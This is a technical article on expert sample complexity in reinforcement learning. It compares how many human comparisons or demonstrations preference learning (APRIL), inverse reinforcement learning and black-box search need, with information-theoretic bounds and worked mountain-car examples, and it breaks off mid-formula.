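# Expert sample complexity: how much human information preference learning, inverse reinforcement learning and black-box search need on shared control tasks

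## What is counted when we count an expert's information?

Expert sample complexity is the amount of information a learning method needs from an expert to produce the behaviour the expert wants. The expert is usually a person, though experiments often use a program instead. It is studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions by trial and error. Many reinforcement learning tasks have no ready formula for scoring behaviour, so a person has to demonstrate the behaviour, judge attempts at it or correct single actions. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used the term when they compared a preference learner with inverse reinforcement learning and the black-box optimiser CMA-ES on two simulated control tasks. Their motivating case was swarm robotics, where the wanted behaviour exists only at the level of the swarm, so an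 expert can hardly write a reward for one robot. The expert can hardly demonstrate the behaviour either, but can still tell which of two runs looks better.

### The mountain car

One of the two tasks was the mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. As Sutton explains in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first move away from the goal and gather speed on the opposite slope.

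Gymnasium, a library of test environments, gives exact numbers for its *Mountain Car* task. The state is the car's position (between −1.2 and 0.6) and velocity (between −0.07 and 0.07). The three actions are push left, coast and push right. At each step the engine changes the velocity by at most 0.001, and gravity changes it by −0.0025 cos(3x), where x is the position. At x = 0, partway up the hill, gravity therefore subtracts 0.0025 from the velocity per step, while the engine can add only 0.001.

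A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. "Push in whichever direction the car is already moving" is a policy, and a decent one. Akrour and colleagues wrote theirs as a small neural network with 37 adjustable numbers. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A reward is a number attached to each step, and the return of a policy π is the total reward it can expect to collect,

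$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h r(s_h)\right],$$

where $s_h$ is the state at step h and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Gymnasium's reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the flag, and a run ends after 200 steps in any case. Without discounting, a policy that needs 120 steps has a return of −120, and every policy that fails has a return of −200, however near it came. Such a reward offers little guidance early on. In one run that Sutton plots, the learner had gone 428 steps without reaching the goal once.

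Akrour and colleagues replaced the reward with a simulated expert that compared trajectories. Their car started at position −0.5 with zero speed and had 1,000 steps. The expert preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer to the top at any point. This rule can rank two failed runs that receive the same score under the standard reward, so the simulated expert supplied some information that the standard reward leaves out.

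### What the expert supplies to each kind of method

In preference-based learning, the expert doesn't have to control the system, only to watch trajectories that the learner has produced and judge which of two is better. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information. The learner uses these comparisons to estimate a utility, a numerical function on trajectories that should agree with the expert's judgements, and looks for a policy that the utility scores highly. It then shows the expert a run of that policy and asks for another comparison. In APRIL, the expert always compares the new run with the best one so far.

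Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a demonstration, a trajectory in which the expert shows the wanted behaviour. The learner looks for a reward function that scores the demonstration higher than the learner's own policies, computes a good policy for that reward, and revises the reward when the new policy scores too well. In classical IRL, the expert does nothing after the demonstration. But the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of states such as a car's speed, and choosing these features takes human knowledge that a count of demonstrations leaves out. Akrour and colleagues list this informed description of the state among the differences between IRL and their own approach.

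Black-box search needs only evaluations of whole runs. The method tries a batch of parameter settings for the policy, then uses scores or a ranking of the resulting runs to choose the next batch. CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution and adapts that distribution using the ranking alone. It builds no model of what the expert wants, so it cannot predict how the expert would judge an unseen run. This matters mainly when a computer cannot score the runs, because a person must then spend time evaluating every candidate.

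### A formal definition

Let $\pi_n$ be the policy that a method returns after n inputs from the expert, and let $J_{\text{target}}$ be the return that it ought to reach. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the expert sample complexity is

$$n(\varepsilon,\delta) = \min\{\,n : \Pr[\,J_{\text{target}} - J(\pi_n) \le \varepsilon\,] \ge 1-\delta\,\}.$$

On the mountain car, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05 would require at least 95 in 100 runs of the whole learning process to end with a policy that averages at most ten steps more than the target. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, with the expert's own return as the target.

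Theorists rarely know n exactly. They bound it from above by giving an algorithm that succeeds with that many inputs, and from below by constructing a problem that no algorithm can solve with fewer. Experimenters usually plot average performance against the number of inputs and read off where the curve meets the target, as Akrour and colleagues did with averages over 101 runs. This test is looser because an average can look acceptable even when a minority of runs fail badly, which the condition on δ would expose.

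The definition also doesn't specify what counts as one input. The unit varies even within imitation learning, which is learning from an expert's behaviour. In the interactive setting of Viano and colleagues, the learner acts and may ask the expert which action to take at the states it visits, and each answer about a state is one input. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also counts single action labels, using a querying rule to pick the time steps at which to request them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) defines an "active sample complexity" that counts the episodes in which the learner consults the expert at any point. If an expert labels every action in one 200-step run of the car, that is 200 inputs when counting labels and one when counting episodes. The episode count would still be one if the expert had labelled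 only a single action.

### Expert cost, environment cost and computing time

A learner also uses trial runs and processor time. Environment sample complexity is the number of environment steps or runs a method needs, whether or not the expert watches them. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin reserve "sample complexity" for interactions with the environment and use "query complexity" for the number of calls to human evaluators.

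An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Learner A asks for 20 comparisons, and before each question it tries 1,000 candidate policies in a simulator and shows the expert the most promising. The expert gives 20 short answers, and the simulator performs 20,000 runs. Learner B records ten drives by a skilled driver and fits a rule that predicts the driver's action from the state, a technique called behaviour cloning. It uses no runs of its own, but it needs an expert who can drive the car. In simulation, A is the better choice, but on a physical car, at a minute per run, it would need about two weeks of continuous driving. The real APRIL has a milder version of the same asymmetry. On the second task, a model of cancer treatment, it scored each candidate policy over 11 trajectories, which are not included in the expert's count.

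A method can, to some extent, choose whether to rely more on expert answers or on trial runs. Wang and colleagues put an interface between the expert and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions still consistent with the expert's answers. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the interface supplies it if the functions in the set give nearly the same value, and asks the expert otherwise. The number of questions then depends on how hard the reward is to learn. An algorithm that needs more trial runs but tolerates the same errors in its reward would not require more questions.

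An independent query count can still be larger than the episode count. For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the expert compares single state-action pairs, their bounds are of the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α measures how sharply the expert's answers respond to differences in reward. The query bound is $SA/(H\alpha^2)$ times the episode bound, so it is the larger of the two when there are many states and episodes are short. Both are upper bounds, and a practical method may need far fewer episodes and queries.

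In some settings, expert data and interaction cannot replace each other. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats a learner that sees features of the expert's behaviour but not the expert's actions. On the hardest problems, the number of interactions this learner needs grows as 1/ε² even with unlimited expert data, and so does the number of expert samples it needs even with unlimited interaction. If the learner can see the actions, it can learn from the recordings alone, as Learner B does. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) suggest in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that demonstrations help the learner estimate the reward, while interaction helps it learn how the environment responds to actions.

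Computing time is a third resource to count, and designers of preference learners often use more of it to reduce the expert's work. *CRED* (2026) designs both the trajectories and the environments in which the expert will compare them. In a user study, its questions were easier to answer and imposed a lower mental workload than those of other methods. This requires a nested search, with an outer loop over environments and an inner loop over trajectories. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, try to limit both computing time and the expert's work. Their method explores at random to avoid a computationally demanding kind of planning, and it collects trajectory pairs in batches and selects the informative ones. Several people can then answer at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of answers.

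A count can also be low because the method uses information collected before counting began. *UBP2* (2026) lists earlier preference learners that need less feedback because they use a reward model trained on similar tasks, a set of recorded transitions, or human demonstrations together with a pretrained model of the environment's dynamics. The demonstrations are expert input too, but a count of comparisons would omit them.

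### Two senses of the term

Akrour and colleagues defined expert sample complexity as the number of bits APRIL needed to match IRL's performance, which was about fifteen on each task, one per comparison. This measure depends on how well IRL does. With worse features, IRL might perform worse, and APRIL would then appear to need less from the expert although APRIL had not changed. In 2012 the standard was high, because IRL found an optimal policy on both tasks. The count also leaves out the demonstration that IRL received at the start, so it does not give the total information each method received.

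In imitation-learning theory, the phrase instead means the number of expert demonstrations a learner needs to satisfy the formal condition above. Li and colleagues list demonstrations and interaction in separate columns of their table of known results. The best general bounds on the number of demonstrations grow as 1/ε for a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state, and typically as 1/ε² for a stochastic expert, whose actions in the same state can vary. Tightening the tolerance on the mountain car from ten steps to one would multiply the first bound by ten and the second by a hundred.

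A count of fifteen means fifteen one-word answers in preference learning but fifteen complete drives in inverse reinforcement learning. Neither count includes the time or effort that each answer or drive takes.

### How the target changes the count

Suppose the fastest possible policy takes 110 steps to reach the flag, the available driver takes 150, and the car's owner would be content with anything under 200. A preference learner might get below 200 after 5 answers, reach 150 after 12 and come close to 110 after 40. Its expert sample complexity is then 5, 12 or 40, depending on whether the target is a satisfactory policy, a match for the expert or the optimal policy. Akrour and colleagues aimed for a satisfactory policy, and cared about estimating the expert's utility accurately only as a means to it. Wang and colleagues, like much of the theory, measure the distance from the optimal policy.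 If the target is to match the expert, a learner that settles at 150 steps has fully succeeded, although a learner that only copies this driver cannot discover that 110 is possible.

"Matching the expert" can also mean two things: reproducing the expert's actions, or only obtaining the same return. If pushing and coasting are equally good in some state and the driver happens to push, only the first kind of learner has to learn to push there. Viano and colleagues analyse the second kind. Their algorithm has to represent only the expert's value function, which is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the expert afterwards. The number of questions it needs depends on the size of the family of value functions it must search. They also prove that this saving requires interaction with the expert. Without further assumptions, any learner that has only recorded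 demonstrations needs a number of them that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy.

Wang and colleagues prove that if an expert's answers depend only on which trajectory has the higher reward, and not on the size of the difference, the optimal policy can remain undetermined however many answers the expert gives. For example, one policy might always need 130 steps while another needs 110 or 160 with equal chance. Which is better depends on how much the expert minds the slow run, and an expert who always picks the faster of two runs never reveals this. An expert who is less consistent when the rewards are close provides more information, because the frequency of inconsistent answers indicates the size of the difference. The problem did not arise in the 2012 mountain car task, which had a fixed start and no noise. Each policy produced a single trajectory,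 so ranking the trajectories also ranked the policies.

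## How much can one comparison or one demonstration tell the learner?

The 2012 experiment compared learning from about fifteen comparisons with learning from a single demonstration. The information in both can be measured in bits, and information theory sets limits on how many bits a learner can gain from either.

### The one-bit limit

Suppose the learner is trying to identify a target θ, which might be a goal, a reward function or a policy. It gives each candidate a probability p(θ), and its uncertainty is the entropy

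$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

With eight equally likely targets the entropy is 3 bits, and with only one possible target it is zero. An answer Y from the expert changes the probabilities. The average fall in entropy is the mutual information between target and answer:

$$I(\theta;Y) = H(\theta) - H(\theta\mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid\theta).$$

The second expression shows that the learner cannot gain more than H(Y), the entropy of the answer. For an answer with two possible values, this is at most one bit, reached only when both values are equally likely. If the learner can already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the answer gives at most 0.47 bits. Akrour and colleagues accordingly describe the ideal question in active learning as one that splits the hypotheses still consistent with earlier answers in half.

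A counting argument turns the limit into a minimum number of questions. After k comparisons, the learner has received one of at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers. Unless it makes random choices, the same sequence always leads it to the same conclusion, so it can reach at most $2^k$ conclusions. Separating N targets without error therefore requires $2^k \ge N$, or

$$k \ge \log_2 N.$$

This limit still holds if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. It also holds if the learner flips coins, because the argument applies to every outcome of the flips. If the N targets are equally likely, a learner with k answers finds the right one with probability at most $2^k/N$.

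A reward with ten weights, each taking one of ten values, has $10^{10}$ candidates, and identifying the right one takes at least 34 comparisons. Adding one decimal digit to every weight roughly doubles that minimum.

Fifteen comparisons can separate at most 32,768 targets. The policy network on the mountain car had 37 adjustable numbers, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 137 billion possible networks. Fifteen answers are too few to identify one particular network, but the learner needs only one of the many that will get the car up the hill. If a single policy can satisfy as many as M of the N possible targets, the lower bound on the number of comparisons drops to $\log_2(N/M)$. A looser tolerance increases M and so reduces this bound. The same counting limits black-box optimisers that see only rankings.

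### Wrong answers

Suppose the expert gives the wrong answer with probability p, whatever the question and whatever happened before. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel, and the most that one answer can then carry is the channel's capacity,

$$C = 1 - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With 10% wrong answers, h(p) is 0.469 and the capacity is about 0.531 bits per answer, so 15 bits require at least 15/0.531 ≈ 28.2 answers, or 29 in whole numbers. With 20% wrong answers, the minimum is 54. These minimums assume the learner must be right almost every time. If it may be wrong one time in twenty, Fano's inequality, which relates error probability to mutual information, lowers the minimum at 10% noise to 27.

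Reaching such a minimum is hard. One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Three repetitions cut the error per question from 10% to 2.8%, but all fifteen majority answers are then right only 65% of the time, after 45 answers from the expert. Seven repetitions raise this to 96% but require 105 answers. A learner that uses all the earlier answers to pick each new question can do better. Repetition also relies on the errors being independent, and a person who misjudges a pair of runs once may well do so again.

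A fixed error rate is also a crude model of a person, who is more likely to slip when two runs are nearly equal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse a common model of this, in which the expert prefers trajectory ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta G(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta G(\xi_2)}},$$

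where G is the total discounted reward of a trajectory and β sets how reliable the expert is. With β = 1, an advantage of one unit of reward gives 73% agreement and an advantage of two gives 88%. The rate of agreement thus gives away the size of the difference, as in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, but measuring that rate takes many answers. After 100 repetitions the standard error is still about four percentage points.

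### What a demonstration contains

Recording a 100-step demonstration with three possible actions at each step takes $100\log_2 3$, or about 158 bits. By this measure, one demonstration would provide as much information as about 158 comparisons at one bit each.

But 158 bits is what it takes to store an arbitrary sequence of actions, and a competent driver would never produce most of them. Suppose the learner knows that a good drive on the mountain car changes action exactly twice. There are then only 58,212 possible sequences of 100 actions, and 16 bits are enough to specify one. Even that can overstate what the learner finds out about the reward. For a reward R and a demonstration D,

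$$I(R;D) \le \min\{H(R),\,H(D)\},$$

so a learner that is choosing between eight rewards can gain at most 3 bits, however long the drive. If it already knows that the car should reach the flag as fast as possible, it gains nothing about the reward. The drive may still spare it the search for the right manoeuvre, and a learner that simply copies actions has a use for the details that a reward learner discards.

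Still, one demonstration usually narrows down the reward more than one comparison does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains this by treating both as choices that the expert makes. In a comparison the expert picks from two trajectories, and in a demonstration, implicitly, from every trajectory available. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and Φ(ξ) holds the feature totals of trajectory ξ, a preference for ξ₁ over ξ₂ means

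$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi_1)-\Phi(\xi_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

One comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane. An optimal demonstration gives one such condition for every alternative action sequence. With three actions and 100 steps there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, though nearly all the resulting conditions follow from the others.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, makes the same contrast between the single judgement a learner gets from a comparison and the action at every time step it gets from a demonstration. He nevertheless builds his methods around comparisons because people's demonstrations are often far from optimal, for instance when a robot has many joints and is difficult to steer by remote control. A learner that treats a clumsy demonstration as optimal will become more certain of the wrong reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources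 of Human Feedback* (2020) reports an instance on a robot task called Fetch, where good demonstrations are hard to give. Starting the preference learner with three demonstrations worked less well than starting it with one, but better than starting it with none. Mutual information is an average calculated under the learner's own assumptions, so it does not account for the possibility that those assumptions are false.

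### Eight goals and a trade-off

If a robot's goal is one of eight cells in a row, and the learner considers them equally likely, identifying the goal takes 3 bits of information. An expert who drives the robot to the goal and stops there supplies all 3 bits in one demonstration.

Three comparisons can also identify the goal cell if the expert prefers whichever run stops closer to it. The learner first shows the expert two runs, which stop in cells 4 and 5. If the expert prefers the run that stops in cell 4, the goal is among the first four cells, and the learner next shows runs that stop in cells 2 and 3. The third comparison is between runs that stop in the two remaining cells, and the expert's preference identifies the goal.

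Three comparisons are enough because the expert takes distance into account. If only arrival counted, a comparison of cells 4 and 5 would usually be between two failures. If the expert could answer "neither", the learner would need up to four comparisons, even though each one would have three possible answers instead of two. Without that option, the expert would have to choose between the two failures at random. The learner can attain the bound of $\log_2 N$ only when it can find questions that divide the candidates evenly.

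In a second task, the robot must cross a site by one of three routes. The corridor takes 10 smooth steps, the yard takes 12 steps with one rough patch, and the road takes 15 smooth steps. The expert minds a rough patch as much as c extra steps, and the learner knows that c is either 1 or 5. The corridor is best in both cases, so the expert always demonstrates it, and the learner gains zero bits about c from any number of demonstrations.

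The learner can determine c from one comparison of the two inferior routes. The yard costs 12 + c, which is either 13 or 17, and the road costs 15, so an expert who prefers the yard has c = 1 and one who prefers the road has c = 5. The learner doesn't need to know c while the corridor is open, but if someone closes it, the robot needs c to choose between the yard and the road.

### What no number of answers can settle

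A reward is partially identifiable when several rewards fit even unlimited data equally well. Skalse and colleagues work out which differences between rewards each kind of data fails to reveal.

One such difference is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, such as the height of the mountain car, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. What the car gains by climbing, it pays back later. Over a complete trajectory the terms cancel until only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on the starting state alone. All runs from the same start shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and every comparison between those runs comes out as before. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of full runs from a fixed start can tell the learner whether this term belongs to the expert's reward.

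Another hidden difference arises when an action has random outcomes. Suppose a push on ice lands the robot on the left or the right with equal chance. Adding one unit of reward for landing on the left and subtracting one for landing on the right leaves the average value of the push unchanged, so the expert behaves the same way and demonstrations can't reveal the change. Noisy comparisons can, because the expert may be asked to judge two runs that differ only in where the robot landed.

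| Unlimited data from | What the learner still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits; the reward in other states is almost free |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping; shifts of reward between random outcomes; rewards for moves the robot can never reach |
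| Noisy comparisons of full runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of full runs | At least everything in the previous row, and the overall scale of the reward |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

Regular errors are informative in demonstrations too, because they show how much better one action is than another, while perfect choices show only which is best. The strong result for fragments depends on comparing fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, and on the learner knowing the exact form of the noise.

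Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the environment in which it was taught, since most of these sources are then sufficient in the limit. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random because, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, an order of preference doesn't determine how large a gamble is worth taking. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) likewise outlines cases in which even all possible pairwise comparisons can be ineffective, and its method also accounts for how much better one demonstration is than another.

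A change of environment makes the ambiguity matter more. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still take any value, on average, for actions whose effects differ in the new environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If runs in a second environment can differ in a way that no two runs in the first do, even unlimited feedback from the first cannot rule out some weights that feedback from the second would. For example, the robot can never learn c from a site with no rough ground. In 200 small random layouts, the rewards consistent with all optimal demonstrations filled a thin wedge in some and a much larger region in others.

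Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the leftover ambiguity could cost. Each piece of feedback confines the reward to a set, and the learner keeps the intersection $\mathcal{R}$ of these sets. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, the smallest loss that the learner can guarantee is

$$\min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

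In their example, a simulated person, Alice, attaches values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories), the rewards consistent with that feedback still allowed any figure from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner could not tell which policy she preferred. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, would limit the error to 0.82, while picking an arbitrary consistent reward could give an error of 1.64.

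Lazzati and Metelli chose that feedback at random, and better questions might have narrowed the range faster. Neither their example nor the table gives a rate of learning. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a data set of a given size contains, which a practitioner would need to know to pick the most efficient source.

### Complete sets of comparisons

Larian and colleagues also prove that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations. They study machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the true reward selects the learner's examples. They measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights consistent with the feedback. The set left by all available comparisons lies strictly inside the set left by all optimal demonstrations. They prove the same for corrections of a run and for emergency stops.

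Most of the proof follows from the definitions. An optimal demonstration implies that the demonstrated run is at least as good as every other run from the same start. Each of those statements is a comparison, so the full set of comparisons includes them all. Any further comparisons can only shrink the set of consistent weights or leave it unchanged. For the set to become strictly smaller, at least one comparison must add new information, and Larian and colleagues assume that one does. Comparing the yard with the road adds new information because no demonstration ranks the two. In the row of eight cells, comparisons add nothing to what the demonstration already implies.

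The proposition therefore applies to complete sets and doesn't establish whether one comparison is more informative than one demonstration. With 1,000 possible runs from a single start, a demonstration of the best run implies 999 comparisons, while the complete set has 499,500. The expert wouldn't have to answer all of them, because many follow from others, but if the runs could be ranked in any order, finding the ranking would take at least 8,530 answers. A reward with few features allows fewer rankings, so the number could be much lower, though the proposition doesn't include an estimate.

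Larian and colleagues tested small budgets on one gridworld with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random, 100 times for each budget, and computed the share of possible weights consistent with that feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget. A single demonstration reduced it to a narrow wedge, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more. They write that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their measurements this did not happen at any budget up to 20.

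This test favours demonstrations in one respect, because it drew the comparisons at random. If each pair of runs were chosen so that the comparison halved the set of remaining candidates, 20 comparisons would shrink the set to about a millionth of its original size. Random pairs did particularly badly in a second set of environments, which had patches of lava. Standing on lava had by far the largest weight in the reward, −8 against −2 for the next largest, but two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched it, so many comparisons were uninformative.

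## How does a preference learner keep its questions few?

A preference learner can ask fewer questions by choosing them well or by having less to learn from the answers. APRIL does both by estimating how useful a question would be before asking it and by learning the expert's utility from a compressed description of each run.

### One round of APRIL

APRIL's expert judges only whether each new run is better than the best one so far. The learner adds each answer to its archive, updates its estimate of the utility and searches for another policy to show the expert.

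Akrour and colleagues describe each trajectory by a vector u of features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them:

$$J(\mathbf{u}) = \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}\rangle = \sum_k w_k u_k.$$

A ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM) fits the weights to the expert's answers. Let $\mathbf{u}_i^+$ be the trajectory that the expert preferred in comparison i, and $\mathbf{u}_i^-$ the other one. After t comparisons the learner solves

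$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,\xi}\; F(\mathbf{w}) = \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{t}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\mathbf{w},\,\mathbf{u}_i^+-\mathbf{u}_i^-\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The constraints require every preferred trajectory to score at least one unit more than its rival. The slack variable ξᵢ makes up any shortfall, with a penalty of C per unit, and Akrour and colleagues set C to 100. If the weights can satisfy every answer, minimising their length selects the direction that makes the smallest score gap between a preferred trajectory and its rival as large as possible. After a few comparisons, many other directions also fit the answers, and APRIL uses this remaining uncertainty to choose its next question.

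### Why the utility is not a function of the network weights

APRIL's policies are neural networks, and the one for the cancer task had 397 weights. Learning directly which weights the expert likes would take too many questions, because the expert judges behaviour, and behaviour can change abruptly with the weights. A tiny change may make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, after which the two runs have nothing in common. A utility defined on the weights would have to jump in the same places, and the learner can't locate those jumps from a few dozen answers.

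APRIL therefore searches over network weights but scores each candidate by its behaviour. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) introduced the description of behaviour that it uses. Whenever the robot's list of current sensor and motor values differs by more than a threshold ε from every list stored so far, the learner stores it as the centre of a new cluster. A trajectory's feature vector gives the share of time the robot spent near each centre. A cluster discovered late gets the value 0 in all earlier trajectories, so the old comparisons remain usable.

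This needs no knowledge of the task, unlike the hand-chosen features of inverse reinforcement learning, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and shares of time don't record the order in which things happened. The learner also cannot work backwards from a desirable behaviour to the weights that would produce it, so it has to propose weights, run the policy and look at the result. This uses trial runs instead of expert answers.

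The 2011 experiments tested both kinds of utility on a simulated robot that had to cross a maze, guided by eight infrared sensors and a network with 121 weights. When the learner fitted the utility to the network weights, it progressed no faster than a search that had no learned utility and showed its candidates directly to the expert. When it fitted the utility to behaviour, it reached the target zone after showing 39 policies on average, compared with 140 for the search without a utility. In a second task, where two robots had to explore an arena together, the learner needed to show about a tenth as many policies as that search.

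In this earlier method, the expert ranked each new policy against all the previous ones. A complete ranking of 39 items can carry up to $\log_2 39!$, or about 154 bits, so the figure of 39 isn't a count of bits. With APRIL, the expert makes only one comparison per run.

### What a question is worth

The 2011 method's fitted utility gave zero weight to any cluster that no earlier run had visited, so new behaviour did not raise a policy's estimated utility. To choose what to show next, Akrour and colleagues therefore added a separate bonus for policies that differed from those in the archive. APRIL replaces the bonus with the expected utility of selection (EUS), a criterion from research on recommender systems.

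Let u* be the best trajectory so far and u a new one. Whichever the expert prefers becomes the best, so if the expert's weights are w, the learner ends the round with a trajectory worth the larger of ⟨w, u⟩ and ⟨w, u*⟩. It doesn't know w, but it can average over the version space W, which contains all weights consistent with the answers so far:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\in W}\big[\max(\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u}\rangle,\ \langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{u}^*\rangle)\big].$$

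The comparison divides W into a part W⁺, where the new trajectory wins, and a part W⁻, where the old one does. Because the utility is linear, averaging it over a part gives the same result as applying the average weights of that part. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two parts, and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}^+$ and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}^-$ their average weights, then

$$\mathrm{EUS}(\mathbf{u}) = p^+\langle\bar{\mathbf{w}}^+,\mathbf{u}\rangle + p^-\langle\bar{\mathbf{w}}^-,\mathbf{u}^*\rangle.$$

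With many features, computing these averages is too expensive, and APRIL makes two approximations. It replaces the average weights of each part with a ranking SVM solution, **w**⁺ or **w**⁻, fitted to the archive plus the supposed outcome of the new comparison. It replaces each probability with 1/F, the inverse of the minimum that the SVM reached, because a small part of the version space leaves only a narrow margin and so forces F up. For a policy π, the approximate criterion is

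$$\mathrm{AEUS}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\langle\mathbf{w}^+,\mathbf{u}\rangle}{F(\mathbf{w}^+)} + \frac{\langle\mathbf{w}^-,\mathbf{u}^*\rangle}{F(\mathbf{w}^-)}\right].$$

### A round with two features

Suppose the learner describes a mountain car run by two features, the share of time spent on the right-hand slope and the share spent on the left-hand slope. Time on the valley floor is not counted. In the first run the car never left the floor, so the run's vector is (0, 0). The second run has the vector (0.4, 0), and the expert preferred it. The weight on the right-hand slope must therefore be positive, but this preference doesn't constrain the weight on the left-hand slope. If all weight vectors have length 1 and every direction is equally likely, the version space is a half circle whose average is (0.64, 0).

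The learner can now show one of three runs:

| Candidate | Utility under the average weights | Chance that it wins | EUS | AEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0): more time on the right | 0.382 | 100% | 0.382 | 0.247 |
| (0.4, 0.5): the left-hand slope as well | 0.255 | 50% | 0.414 | 0.585 |
| (0.4, 0.05): barely any time on the left | 0.255 | 50% | 0.271 | 0.025 |

A learner that relied on its average weights would show the expert (0.6, 0), but the expert's answer is already certain, so it would give no information. The expert may or may not prefer the run with the vector (0.4, 0.5). If not, the learner still has the old run, and if so, it has found a much better one. The third candidate also divides the version space in half, so the answer would give a full bit of information, but the run would be only a small improvement even if the expert preferred it. EUS thus differs from a pure measure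 of information, which would rate the last two candidates equally.

The approximation scores the run (0.4, 0.5) by finding a weight vector for each possible answer. The archive requires 0.4w₁ ≥ 1. If the new run wins, 0.5w₂ ≥ 1 must also hold, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (2.5, 2), with F = 5.125. If it loses, the solution is (2.5, −2), with the same F. The new run is worth 2 under the first vector and the old run is worth 1 under the second, so the score is 2/5.125 + 1/5.125 = 0.585. For the run (0.6, 0), a loss would contradict the earlier answer, so the slack penalty pushes F up to about 153 and that outcome adds almost nothing to the score.

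The approximation puts the three candidates in the right order here but distorts the distances between them. The factors 1/F do not add up to one, and they give more weight to runs that differ clearly from the best so far. The score also takes a lot of computation, because each trajectory needs two SVM fits. On the cancer task, with 11 trajectories per policy, that is 22 fits for each candidate the learner considers.

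Akrour and colleagues checked the approximation on an artificial problem in which the learner searched 1,000 random points for the one with the highest hidden utility. In 10 to 100 dimensions, AEUS performed much like an estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. The advantage of AEUS over picking points at random shrank as dimensions increased. The main experiment didn't include a version of APRIL that chose policies at random, so it doesn't show how much of the low number of questions came from how APRIL chose them and how much from the description of behaviour.

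### Learning from ten-step fragments

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, compared chosen questions with random ones. They also showed the expert two short runs from the same starting state, usually ten steps each. An APRIL run on the mountain car can last 1,000 steps, and the expert has to judge all of it at once.

A ten-step fragment may be too short to reveal whether the car will reach the top, so the expert needs another basis for judging. Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy θ* in mind and prefers the fragment that looks more like what this policy would have done. They measure the dissimilarity of two fragments by adding up, step by step, the distances between their states and between their actions. If d(ξ, θ*) is the expected dissimilarity between fragment ξ and a run of the target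 policy from the same state, the expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

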